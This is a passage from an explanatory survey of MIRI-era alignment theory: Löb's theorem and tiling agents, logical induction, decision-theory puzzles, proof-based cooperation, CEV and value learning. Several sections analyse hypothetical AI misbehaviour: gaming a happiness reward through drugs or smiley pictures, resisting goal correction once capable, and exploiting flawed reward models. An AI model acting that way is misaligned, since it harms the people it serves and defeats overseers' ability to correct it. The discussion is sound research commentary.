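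Nayebi's agents need not start with the same beliefs. He proved that in the worst case, the amount they have to communicate grows with both the number of objectives (M) and the number of agents (N), however rational the agents are. He also gave procedures for reaching agreement, but these require more communication as the number of situations a task can involve rises. His assumption that all the agents are trying to agree makes the problem easier, while the worst case may be much harder than the ordinary one. Nayebi concluded that people should not try to put all human values into an AI, but should choose a smaller number of objectives that matter most.

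This result comes closer than Rice's theorem to ruling out a whole programme, one that needs everybody and an AI to agree in detail about everything. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal had a similarly broad scope, though the AI was supposed to work out most of what people want without asking them. The result favours the limited, task-directed AI that MIRI's researchers later preferred.

### Which plans the theorems exclude

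Rice's theorem rules out building an AI in any way at all and then relying on a universal checker to decide whether it is safe. That matters to a regulator who hopes to certify whatever companies send in. It is also a warning about trained systems, because nobody chose their inner workings to be easy to check, although it may still be possible to prove a particular network safe. Alfonseca and colleagues show that no guard can stop every harmful program without also stopping some harmless ones.

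MIRI's researchers wanted to choose a design and prove that it would keep its goal. The theorem that threatens this plan is Löb's, which is the source of the Löbian obstacle.

The objection about models and specifications is more serious for MIRI, although no theorem supports it. The problem with models is the smaller one, because whether an AI keeps its goal is largely a question about programs, so a proof would need a much less complete description of the outside world than Dalrymple's guarantees do. The problem with specifications is greater, because the proof would protect a bad goal just as well as a good one, as Yudkowsky had conceded to Karnofsky.

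## How far the mathematical problems gave way

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about how far a formal system can confirm its own reliability. A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving theorems from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. One might expect such a system to prove, for every statement P, that if it can prove P then P is true. Löb found that it can do this only for statements it can prove anyway. If □P stands for "the system can prove P", his theorem is:

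If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The proof relies on a sentence S that is equivalent to "if the system can prove S, then P". Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 how to write self-referring sentences like this in the language of arithmetic.

1. From the definition of S, the system proves S → (□S → P).
2. It can check that proof and reason about combining proofs, so it proves □S → (□□S → □P).
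3. It also proves □S → □□S, because anything it can prove, it can prove to be provable. Steps 2 and 3 give □S → □P.
4. If the system also proves □P → P, it now has □S → P. That is equivalent to S, so it has proved S.
5. Since it has proved S, it can prove □S, and P follows.

Putting "0 = 1" for P gives Gödel's better-known result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

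The argument needs only self-referring sentences and the abilities used in steps 2 and 3, so it applies well beyond arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent once an agent can form such sentences. In the logic S5, for example, whatever an agent knows is true, so □P → P holds for every P. By Löb's theorem, the agent would then know every statement, including the false ones. The difficulty therefore doesn't come just from MIRI's choice to model agents as theorem provers. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency.

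### An agent that builds its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to an AI that redesigns itself. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an agent controls a dam and must never let the water rise over the wall. It acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. It is now considering whether to hand the controls to a faster successor that has the same axioms and follows the same rule. It would have to reason like this:

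1. The successor takes an action b only after finding a proof that b is safe. So if it takes b, then □(b is safe).
2. To conclude that b really is safe, the first agent needs □(b is safe) → (b is safe).
3. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can already prove that b is safe.

The first agent would therefore have to check in advance every action its successor might take, and there would be little point in building a more capable one. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. The mathematician Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), pointed out that delegating is harder than approving a single action, because the agent has to affirm in general that all of its successor's judgements will be correct, which it cannot do even for its own judgements.

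One way around the obstacle is to give the first agent stronger axioms than its successor. T0 is Peano arithmetic. T1 is T0 plus the assumption, for every statement P, that if T0 proves P then P is true. T2 adds the same assumption about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T1 can trust a successor that uses T0, because its extra axioms supply the missing step. If the dam's first controller uses T4, control can pass down as follows.

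| Generation | Axioms it uses | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T4 | One that uses T3 |
| 2 | T3 | One that uses T2 |
| 3 | T2 | One that uses T1 |
| 4 | T1 | One that uses T0 |
| 5 | T0 | None that uses full Peano arithmetic |

The fifth controller can still run the dam, but it cannot approve a sixth unless the sixth uses even weaker axioms. Starting with a theory that combines T0, T1, T2 and all the rest does not help either. A controller using that theory can trust each of them, but its successor has to use a particular one, such as T1000, which again allows only a finite number of further successors.

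This may not matter much to an engineer. A program can state the axioms of T1,000,000 almost as briefly as those of T4, and few projects need a million successors. But the example shows that proof alone does not explain why a reasoner should trust an equally good one. Each generation can also prove fewer theorems than the one before, which is odd for a machine meant to improve itself.

### What it costs to avoid the obstacle

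Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to avoid the countdown. According to Weaver, they gave two constructions of an endless line of agents in which each agent can prove that it should activate the next and none falls below a fixed level of mathematical strength. One of these, parametric polymorphism, adds a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. Each agent may rely on its successor's proofs with κ − 1 in place of κ. Because κ has no definite value, all the agents can use the same axioms. However, each agent establishes only this reduced version of the claim that whatever its successor proves is true, never the claim itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought that they had only partly addressed the underlying puzzles, and they left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

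Unlimited trust would not be desirable either. In Yudkowsky's "procrastination paradox", an agent's goal is for somebody to press a button eventually. Each day it can press the button or leave the job to an identical successor. If it trusts the successor completely, it can prove that the successor will get the button pressed, so it does nothing today. The successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. A satisfactory theory therefore has to let an agent trust its successor enough to delegate a task, but not so much that the task can be delegated forever.

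Weaver mentioned another possible restriction, letting a machine rewrite only some parts of its own source code. This is much easier to arrange, but the machine then can't improve the protected parts, which might include its methods of reasoning.

Another approach was to replace proof with probability. A formal language cannot contain its own definition of truth, because someone could then write the sentence "this sentence is not true". In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked whether a language could instead contain its own probabilities. They wanted a rule P that gives every sentence φ a probability and is also right about itself, in the following sense for any fractions a and b:

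if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

They proved that such a rule exists. It handles paradoxes by leaving the reasoner slightly uncertain about the exact values of its own probabilities. Consider a sentence L equivalent to "P(L) < 0.5". If P(L) were below 0.5, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to L. If P(L) were above 0.5, P would assign probability 0 to "P(L) < 0.5", and therefore to L. Both are contradictions, so P(L) must be exactly 0.5. The reasoner is certain that P(L) lies within any given margin of 0.5, such as between 0.499 and 0.501, but it is uncertain whether P(L) is below 0.5.

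This is an elegant result about self-reference, but it is some way from an agent that can build a successor. The proof shows that P exists but gives no practical way to calculate it. Also in 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he did not show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. It is also doubtful that every useful machine would meet the obstacle, since people routinely predict their own behaviour and delegate to colleagues without a proof that anyone's reasoning is sound.

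### A market in mathematical statements

Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π should presumably think there is about a 10% chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory rules this out. If the digit is a 7, the axioms of arithmetic imply it, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. This is the problem of logical uncertainty from the 2014 agenda. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a solution based on a stock market.

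The market sells shares in every sentence of a formal language. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. A slow process publishes theorems. By day n, it might have published every theorem that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters. Traders are programs that read the price history each day and decide what to buy and sell. A trader is "efficient" if the time it takes to choose a strategy for day n grows no faster than some power of n, such as n² or n³.

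Suppose the market keeps pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at risk. By day 1,000 it has spent $500 on shares worth $1,000, and its profit will keep growing without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader exploits the market. They value its holdings each day in every way that the theorems published so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the market if, over all days, these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

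The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader can exploit the market. A set of prices that meets it is a logical inductor. The criterion weakens an older standard for rational belief, which requires that no bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit from the reasoner. Anyone who has not worked out all the consequences of the axioms fails the older test, because a bookmaker who has worked out one they missed can win money from them.

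The main theorem is that a computer can calculate such prices, whatever process publishes the theorems. This is difficult because the prices have to account for how traders will react to them. For example, a sentence might be true only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would leave the market with no stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously as prices change, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Each day, their algorithm combines more traders from a list of all the efficient ones into a "supertrader" and sets prices that the supertrader cannot exploit.

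Many properties of good reasoning then follow from the criterion, and the proofs mostly take the same form. If prices lacked the property, some trader could exploit them. For instance, if the price of a sentence fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must eventually settle down. The main properties are:

- **Coherence:** if the market ran forever, its prices would obey all the laws of probability, with every theorem at $1 and every contradiction at nothing.
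- **Timely learning:** prices recognise patterns before proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes 1 day to run on its first input, 10 on its second and 100 on its third. On its seventh it would need a million days. After some point, the market will nevertheless be nearly certain by day n that the program's output on input n is 0, 1 or 2.
- **Statistical patterns:** if no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the market learns to give each digit a probability of about 10%.
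- **Self-trust:** the market learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current prices, to expect its later prices to be better, and to trust the consistency of the axioms it works from.

The last property makes the Löbian obstacle less serious. A consistent system cannot prove that its axioms are consistent, but a reasoner can still learn to be very confident that they are.

Garrabrant and colleagues also listed 17 properties that they or earlier writers had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. Their algorithm has 12 of them. It lacks Gaifman inductivity, which means becoming certain of a general rule after seeing every example of it, and no computable method can combine this with full coherence in the limit. It also isn't efficient and cannot direct its effort to the questions that matter for a decision. They thought its status on the remaining two was interesting but unclear.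 One of these was giving sensible answers to questions about impossible situations.

"Logical Induction" describes its algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Most of the algorithm's guarantees concern what happens eventually. It is guaranteed to learn patterns in a timely manner, but there is no useful limit on how long the market takes to start doing so. The paper also notes that limiting the traders' computing time more strictly would produce a faster but less capable reasoner. This is a start on a method of approximation, but much less than Shannon gave chess programmers.

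Logical induction still comes closest to what Soares wanted from theory. In 2014 researchers had no agreed idea of what a solution would look like, and two years later they had an exact criterion and an algorithm that met it. Critics who thought the problems were too vague to make progress on were wrong about this problem.

### Five dollars or ten

Soares and Fallenstein had also asked how a program should reason about actions it will not take. A simple case shows why this is hard. Suppose a program can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 will bring it more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. This looks safe because $5 is less than $10.

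Now let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". The program knows its own source code, so it can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove P. Then I will find a proof that the $5 is better, and I will take it.
2. I will then get $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. I will not take the $10. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is also true.
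4. Therefore, if I can prove P, P is true.

By Löb's theorem, the program can prove P. If it searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5. Its logic is correct and P is true, but P is a misleading guide to action because its second half is true only because the program will not take the $10. A sound choice depends on how much the program would have received if it had taken the $10, which ordinary "if" statements do not express.

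An obvious repair is to make the program defy predictions about itself. If it proves that it will take the $5, it immediately takes the $10. A consistent program will then never prove in advance what it will do, so the trick with false conditions no longer works. But *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a dilemma. An agent that follows proofs about its own action may follow misleading ones, while an agent willing to defy them has trouble with the "troll bridge" problem.

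In this puzzle an agent gains 10 if it crosses a bridge safely, loses 10 if the bridge collapses, and gets nothing if it stays where it is. A troll will destroy the bridge only if the agent crosses because its axioms are inconsistent. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to a collapse. It would then cross only if it found a proof that it would stay and did the opposite. It could find such a proof only if its axioms were inconsistent, in which case the troll would destroy the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to a collapse, then crossing does lead to a collapse. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to a collapse, and it stays where it is, even though a consistent agent could have crossed safely.

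Agents that learn from experience can avoid the $5 mistake by occasionally choosing at random, since they then find out what the $10 note is worth. But they learn only what happens after a random choice. If a troll destroyed the bridge whenever an agent crossed at random, the agent would learn never to cross, even if crossing deliberately would have been safe.

These examples are artificial, and no commercial system is known to have lost money this way. But they show that a seemingly sensible definition of a good decision can fail in the simplest possible case. Researchers have found exactly where the reasoning goes wrong but have no generally accepted replacement for it.

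### Programs that cooperate by proof

The same theorem produced the programme's clearest success, which concerns the prisoner's dilemma, the game mentioned in the agenda. Suppose two programs each get $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Each program gets $1 more by betraying, whatever the other does, so in the standard analysis both betray and get $1 each.

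The analysis changes if each program can read the other's source code before it moves. Earlier researchers had considered programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Two such programs cooperate with each other, but they stop if somebody changes even one irrelevant character in one of them.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Bárász, Christiano, Benya Fallenstein, Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Yudkowsky used proofs instead. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise betrays. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. To see why, let C be the statement that both cooperate. If C is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both do. Therefore □C → C, and by Löb's theorem C is provable,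 so they cooperate and get $2 each.

The two programs need not be copies, or even written in the same programming language. If FairBot's axioms prove nothing false, no opponent can exploit it, because FairBot cannot prove that an opponent will cooperate when that opponent is going to betray it.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would make an extra dollar by betraying it. A more complicated program, PrudentBot, betrays that opponent and gets the extra dollar. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also checks that its opponent would betray a program that always betrays. It still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

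FairBot as first defined may search through infinitely many proofs. In 2016 Andrew Critch, one of the researchers behind logical induction, proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited memory and computing time, which lets them cooperate in the same way. The researchers got further on this problem than on the others because they answered an exact question, with a surprising result, and then removed the unrealistic assumption of unlimited computation.

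The method still requires each side to read the other's program and prove what it will do. It suits two short programs written for the purpose. Two companies' AI agents negotiating a contract would have to expose their internal workings to each other, and even then nobody knows how to prove much about what a large trained network will do in a negotiation.

### What the researchers thought was left

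*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is a four-part survey of the open problems, first published as a series of illustrated posts in 2018. It builds on the agenda's point that a real agent, unlike AIXI, is part of the world it reasons about. The usual theory treats an agent like someone playing a video game, but a real agent is more like a character inside the game. It is also smaller than the world it has to understand.

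- **Decision theory:** an agent inside the world cannot treat the result of each action as the output of a known function, because it is itself one of the things that determine what happens. The $5 and $10 problem belongs here.
- **World models:** an agent cannot contain a complete and exact copy of a world that contains the agent. It has to reason with models that are too simple, and these may all be wrong. Logical uncertainty, a separate topic in 2014, had become part of this problem.
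- **Robust delegation:** an agent has to pass its goals on to a successor that may be more intelligent than it is. The Löbian obstacle is one difficulty. Another is that a successor which pursues a measurable stand-in for the goal may do well on the measure and badly on the goal.
- **Subsystem alignment:** an agent consists of parts, and these may work against each other. If it searches for a good way of solving problems, for example, it may find a subsystem with aims of its own.

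Researchers had made some progress on world models. In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano published work on "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even when that program can consult the same device. A reflective oracle avoids paradoxes by answering at random when a question has no stable answer. With its help, agents as powerful as AIXI can model each other without an endless regress, and they play games as standard game theory predicts. But this replaces one idealisation with another, because ordinary computers cannot answer all the questions such a device would have to answer.

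Subsystem alignment is probably the part of the survey closest to people's worries about trained systems, but it had no heading of its own in the 2014 agenda. The list of problems had therefore not simply become shorter. Work on the original problems had produced a better description of what was missing, which was of some use, but it had not made it any clearer when a usable theory would arrive.

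### Agents with no wish to change themselves

Work on tiling continued slowly. LessWrong's *tiling agents* page lists a variation on the κ method in 2014, a very early draft using another kind of logic in 2015, and a preliminary attempt with probabilities in 2018. Another 2018 post is titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard". In November 2024 Demski, who had left MIRI earlier that year, appealed in *Seeking Collaborators* for help with the problem, which he described as the question of when one intelligence can trust another.

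In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) gave some positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. They say that an agent trusts another agent, which may be its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify that agent when given the chance. This definition could also apply to people deciding whether to trust an AI, or to an AI deciding whether to leave human decisions alone, which is one way of describing corrigibility.

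Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its present circumstances. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that has just seen heads gains nothing by paying, but before the toss a commitment to pay is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average. An updateless agent therefore pays, and has no reason to rewrite itself before the toss to ensure that it will, as an ordinary agent would like to do.

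The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy at once, deciding in advance what it will do in every situation it might face. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is "fair", meaning that results depend only on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equivalent that produces the same behaviour without it, so self-modification can never be strictly better. The proof takes a few lines, but they found it unsatisfying because an agent that has already decided everything does not have to trust anyone, and no powerful agent could make all its decisions in advance.

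A more realistic agent makes one choice at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose a red or a green button twice, with its memory wiped in between. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds, and nothing for one of each. If it assigns probability q to its other choice being red, green has an expected value of $10(1 − q) and red has an expected value of $5q. When q is more than two-thirds, it chooses red even though two greens would pay twice as much as two reds, so it might well want to modify itself.

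Demski and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind will not prefer to modify itself if five assumptions hold. Each self-modification can change only one of the agent's future choices. Forcing a later choice must be exactly as good as learning that the agent would make it anyway. The agent must not expect coordination failures like the one with the buttons, and it must know which rule it uses to decide. It must also value a choice accurately or too highly before it knows what the choice will be. They compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

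The result meets Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 condition that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict. It avoids the Löbian obstacle because the agent does not rely on proof. However, the result depends heavily on the assumption about knowing the value of an unknown choice. A computer with limited time would have to estimate that value, so the problem of logical uncertainty returns.

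Logical induction does not yet solve the problem of updateless reasoning. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, but a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. The agent also has to plan for every set of beliefs it might later hold, but a description of one such set is far longer than any sentence the inductor currently assigns a probability to. Demski and colleagues sketch a modified version by Sam Eisenstat that addresses this second problem, and guess at further conditions that might lead to "more realistic (if still woefully unrealistic)" theorems. They call their results mathematical sketches and say that the theory is a long way from giving practical advice.

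Demski's current project, according to MATS's *Abram Demski* page, uses two logical inductors to study when one should trust the other. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents the progress of AI. This question is closer to the one developers face than whether an agent should approve its own copy. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) still cites the 2013 work, alongside recent papers on systems that automate scientific research.

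On this record, the problems were tractable in Soares and Fallenstein's sense, since small groups made immediate progress on them. Four of the six results below date from 2013 to 2016, when people could still hope that practical versions would soon follow. So far only proof-based cooperation has moved from ideal agents to ones with limited resources, and it did so within about two years.

| Problem | Best result | What remains |
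|---|---|---|
| Trusting a successor | Endless lines of agents that approve one another (2013), and conditions under which an updateless agent leaves itself unchanged (2025) | The first constructions are artificial, and the later theorem assumes that an agent can value choices it has not yet worked out |
| Reasoning about one's own probabilities | A consistent rule that is right about its own values to any chosen precision (2013) | Nobody has a practical way to calculate it |
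| Logical uncertainty | An exact criterion and an algorithm that meets it (2016) | The algorithm is impractical, has no useful limit on learning time and cannot choose what to think about |
| Judging actions the agent will not take | A precise account of how misleading proofs arise, with repairs for simple cases | The repairs fail in cases such as the troll bridge, and there is no accepted general theory |
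| Cooperation between programs | FairBot and PrudentBot (2014), with a version of the method for limited computers (2016) | Each side must be able to read the other's program and prove what it will do |
| Agents that are part of their world | Reflective oracles, which let equally powerful agents model each other (2015) | The device is imaginary, and real agents must use models much simpler than the world |

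## Whether human values can be specified and correction accepted

Most of these results would help an agent keep whatever goal it starts with. The other two branches of the 2014 agenda concern whether people can specify a goal worth keeping and whether an AI will let people change its goal.

### What coherent extrapolated volition leaves open

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), starts from the difference between what people choose and what they want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for B, because he would choose B if he knew the facts. CEV extends this idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had developed further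 together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

Yudkowsky named three things that make a prediction of what someone would want less trustworthy. "Spread" is unpredictability. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone wants a banana only until he gets one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is now. Yudkowsky proposed that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, and that preventing something should take less agreement than making it happen. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, he wrote, a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

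A programmer could not write the code from this description. Yudkowsky described the central calculation as "something complicated", and said that an ordinary program could never do it, so people would have to teach it to a general AI. He also left open choices that could change the answer. For example, he would start with everyone now alive and use the result to decide whether to include chimpanzees. The programmers would need only a satisfactory first definition of volition, which the AI could use to find a better one, but he admitted that different first definitions might lead to different final ones. The LessWrong wiki's page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* adds that human values may not converge at all.

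It is also unclear how anyone would check the result. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. But most Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, partly because of changes that people now think were clearly right. A judge's horror would therefore be poor evidence of a mistake, and without a judge, people would have to trust the calculation.

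Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objected in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that only a superintelligent AI could work out what Yudkowsky's earlier definition of friendliness meant, and that nothing precise guided the AI's learning before it reached that level. CEV has the same gap. Yudkowsky saw it as a plan for the last stage, after the technical problems had been solved. In 2004 he called one of these problems, keeping a goal fixed through self-modification, "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". The next twenty years of work on tiling agents suggest that he was too optimistic.

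### Smiles and smiling faces

Hibbard wanted machines to learn what is good for people by observing them. In 2001 he proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as fixed "emotional values". The more intelligent machines would be rewarded when people were happy and penalised when they were not.

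Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quoted and answered two objections from Yudkowsky. A machine with this goal could satisfy it by giving people a drug, "euphoride", or by making quintillions of tiny mannequins that looked and sounded happy. In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with tiny pictures of smiling faces and cited Hibbard's article as an example of technical failure.

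Hibbard replied in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognised human expressions better than any person could and would not be fooled by a smiley. In 2004 he had changed the design so that the machine would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, guided by whether people agreed with it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

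Part of Yudkowsky's answer was that a weak AI cannot fill the galaxy with smileys, so its trainers never get the chance to mark them as wrong. Once the AI can do so, the trainers' frowns count for little against a vast number of tiny smiles. Yudkowsky (2006) also argued that the AI would not look over its own code and hand it back if it found a fault, because "The AI *is* the code."

He also distinguished between telling two things apart and putting them in different classes. In the example that Hibbard (2006) quoted in his next email, an AI learns from three human smiles, marked as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad. It then encounters 18 new things, including two human smiles, three smileys, some galaxies and some very small factories. It can easily tell the smileys from the human smiles. But the original 15 examples fit a rule that counts both as good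 and also one that counts only the human smiles, so more computing power will not show which rule the trainers had in mind.

Hibbard answered that people agree on classifications all the time, that almost nobody thinks a molecular smiley is a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if rewarded for it. He has turned out to be largely right about learning categories, since trained systems now routinely classify unusual cases as most people would. But his answer moves the difficulty to the reward for agreement. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine might fill the world with tiny loudspeakers chirping their approval. It could do this without confusing loudspeakers with people, if its reward actually responds to loudspeakers.

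Hibbard later accepted a related criticism, writing in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that his 2001 proposal might cause AI to alter humans so that they expressed more happiness. This is much closer to the drug example than to the smiley example. By then he listed MIRI as one of his affiliations.

Hibbard's remedy used two systems. One would only observe people and build a model of them. The other would act, judging each possible future by what the modelled people of today would think of it. The AI would then gain nothing by changing the people of tomorrow, since their opinions would not affect its judgement. But people's values change, and Hibbard did not want the future run according to today's prejudices any more than he wanted the present run according to those of past centuries. He therefore had the AI relearn people's values at regular intervals. He and Yudkowsky had started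 from opposite positions, but both had to decide how far the judgement of present people should bind later people who may know better.

### Would an intelligent machine notice the mistake?

Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State, went further than Hibbard. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he argued that the whole class of stories in which an AI programmed to be friendly does something dreadful is logically incoherent. The title refers to an AI built to make people happy that does so by putting them on a drip. Such a machine would have to know everything about people, including that they would hate this, and still conclude that the drip was what "happy" meant. Loosemore thought that trying to build it would most likely produce a system that immediately detected the fault in its own design. In the essay version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory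 of AI Motivation*, the system then corrects itself.

Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, had answered this line of argument in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013). He argued that an AI can understand what people meant and still have no motive to act on it, as the cancer example in the 2014 agenda illustrates. He added that programmers would have to make the AI care about their meaning while it was still too weak to understand that meaning fully. By the time it could explain their mistake, he argued, it would have no reason to want the mistake corrected.

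Bensinger is right that nothing forces a system to compare its goal with its makers' intentions. Somebody has to build in the comparison, and Loosemore largely assumed it would be there. His objection is stronger for a machine that receives its goal as a sentence and uses everything it knows to interpret it. If such a machine misunderstood "make people happy", that would be a failure of intelligence, as he said. In 2014 it was unusual to imagine giving an AI its goal this way. People now give language models most of their instructions like this, but training still determines whether a model acts on what it has understood.

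### One behaviour, two opposite goals

Hibbard's plan and CEV both require a machine to infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone is never enough to do this. They model a person as a reward R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

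Suppose Ann buys coffee every morning when she could buy tea. At least three explanations fit.

| Ann's planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | What Ann buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Chooses the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Chooses coffee whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Coffee |

An AI that believes the first explanation will bring Ann coffee, while one that believes the second will take her coffee away, because it thinks she is perfectly bad at getting what she wants. Watching her for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Asking Ann doesn't settle it either, because "I like coffee" is another piece of behaviour, and a person who always acts against her own interests could say it too.

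In such cases, scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Here simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. The first two explanations are nearly the same length, because turning one into the other takes only two changes of sign. The third is close to the shortest possible, since it contains little more than the behaviour itself. The true account of a person is probably much longer. For example, people will pay more for something after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a true account has to state how much of each price is bias and how much is desire. A preference for simplicity may therefore lead the AI away from the truth. This last step is an argument rather than a proof, and the whole result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

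Armstrong and Mindermann saw "no reason for despair". People judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. An AI needs some of these "normative assumptions" too, such as that people more often want what they choose calmly than what they choose in a panic. Engineers who train a system on human approval already rely on one when they assume that approval usually means the person likes the answer.

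The theorem therefore shows that an AI cannot learn people's values just by watching them if it starts with no assumptions about them. An AI may still be able to learn values with some help, but the theorem does not establish how much help is enough.

### Language models and the early argument

By 2023 language models could discuss moral dilemmas sensibly and say which outcomes most people would consider terrible. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) that this should change people's minds about the early case for pessimism. He said MIRI had thought it very hard to obtain any usable function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person does, though he didn't claim that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand people forever. He thought GPT-4 came close to being such a function. Anybody could describe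 a case to it and read its judgement, long before superintelligence existed.

Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that the difficulty had always been making the right values motivate an AI. They had expected a capable AI to understand human values, so a model that did so neither surprised nor reassured them.

The early texts support both sides. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky already expected a general AI to learn about people's wishes, which fits MIRI's reply. But at the 2013 meeting he doubted that an AI would naturally form the human concept of manipulation. Models have since learned many such concepts from text without anyone defining them. This makes one part of value specification much easier than it looked, even if MIRI did not consider it the main part.

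Barnett's argument also suggests that developers could influence an agent's motives by training it to do what the model judges to be good. The risk is that the model judges ordinary cases reliably but becomes unreliable when an agent searches hard for a high score. Suppose the model mistakes one bad plan in every thousand for an excellent one. It would do well in almost any ordinary test. But if an agent considers a million plans, of which ten are excellent, about 1,000 bad plans will also look excellent. If the agent picks at random from all the plans that look excellent, it will choose a bad one about 99% of the time.

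How much errors in an AI's values matter depends on what the AI is built to do and whether people can correct it later. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that even small flaws may be serious in an AI that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can, but argues that nobody needs to build such an AI. One that follows instructions safely can tolerate more error in its values. This position is close to MIRI's later preference for limited AI and to Christiano's view that "good enough" may be enough. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) likewise reports less worry than before, mainly because of how language models work, though it opposes letting an AI align itself unsupervised.

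### The price of a shutdown button

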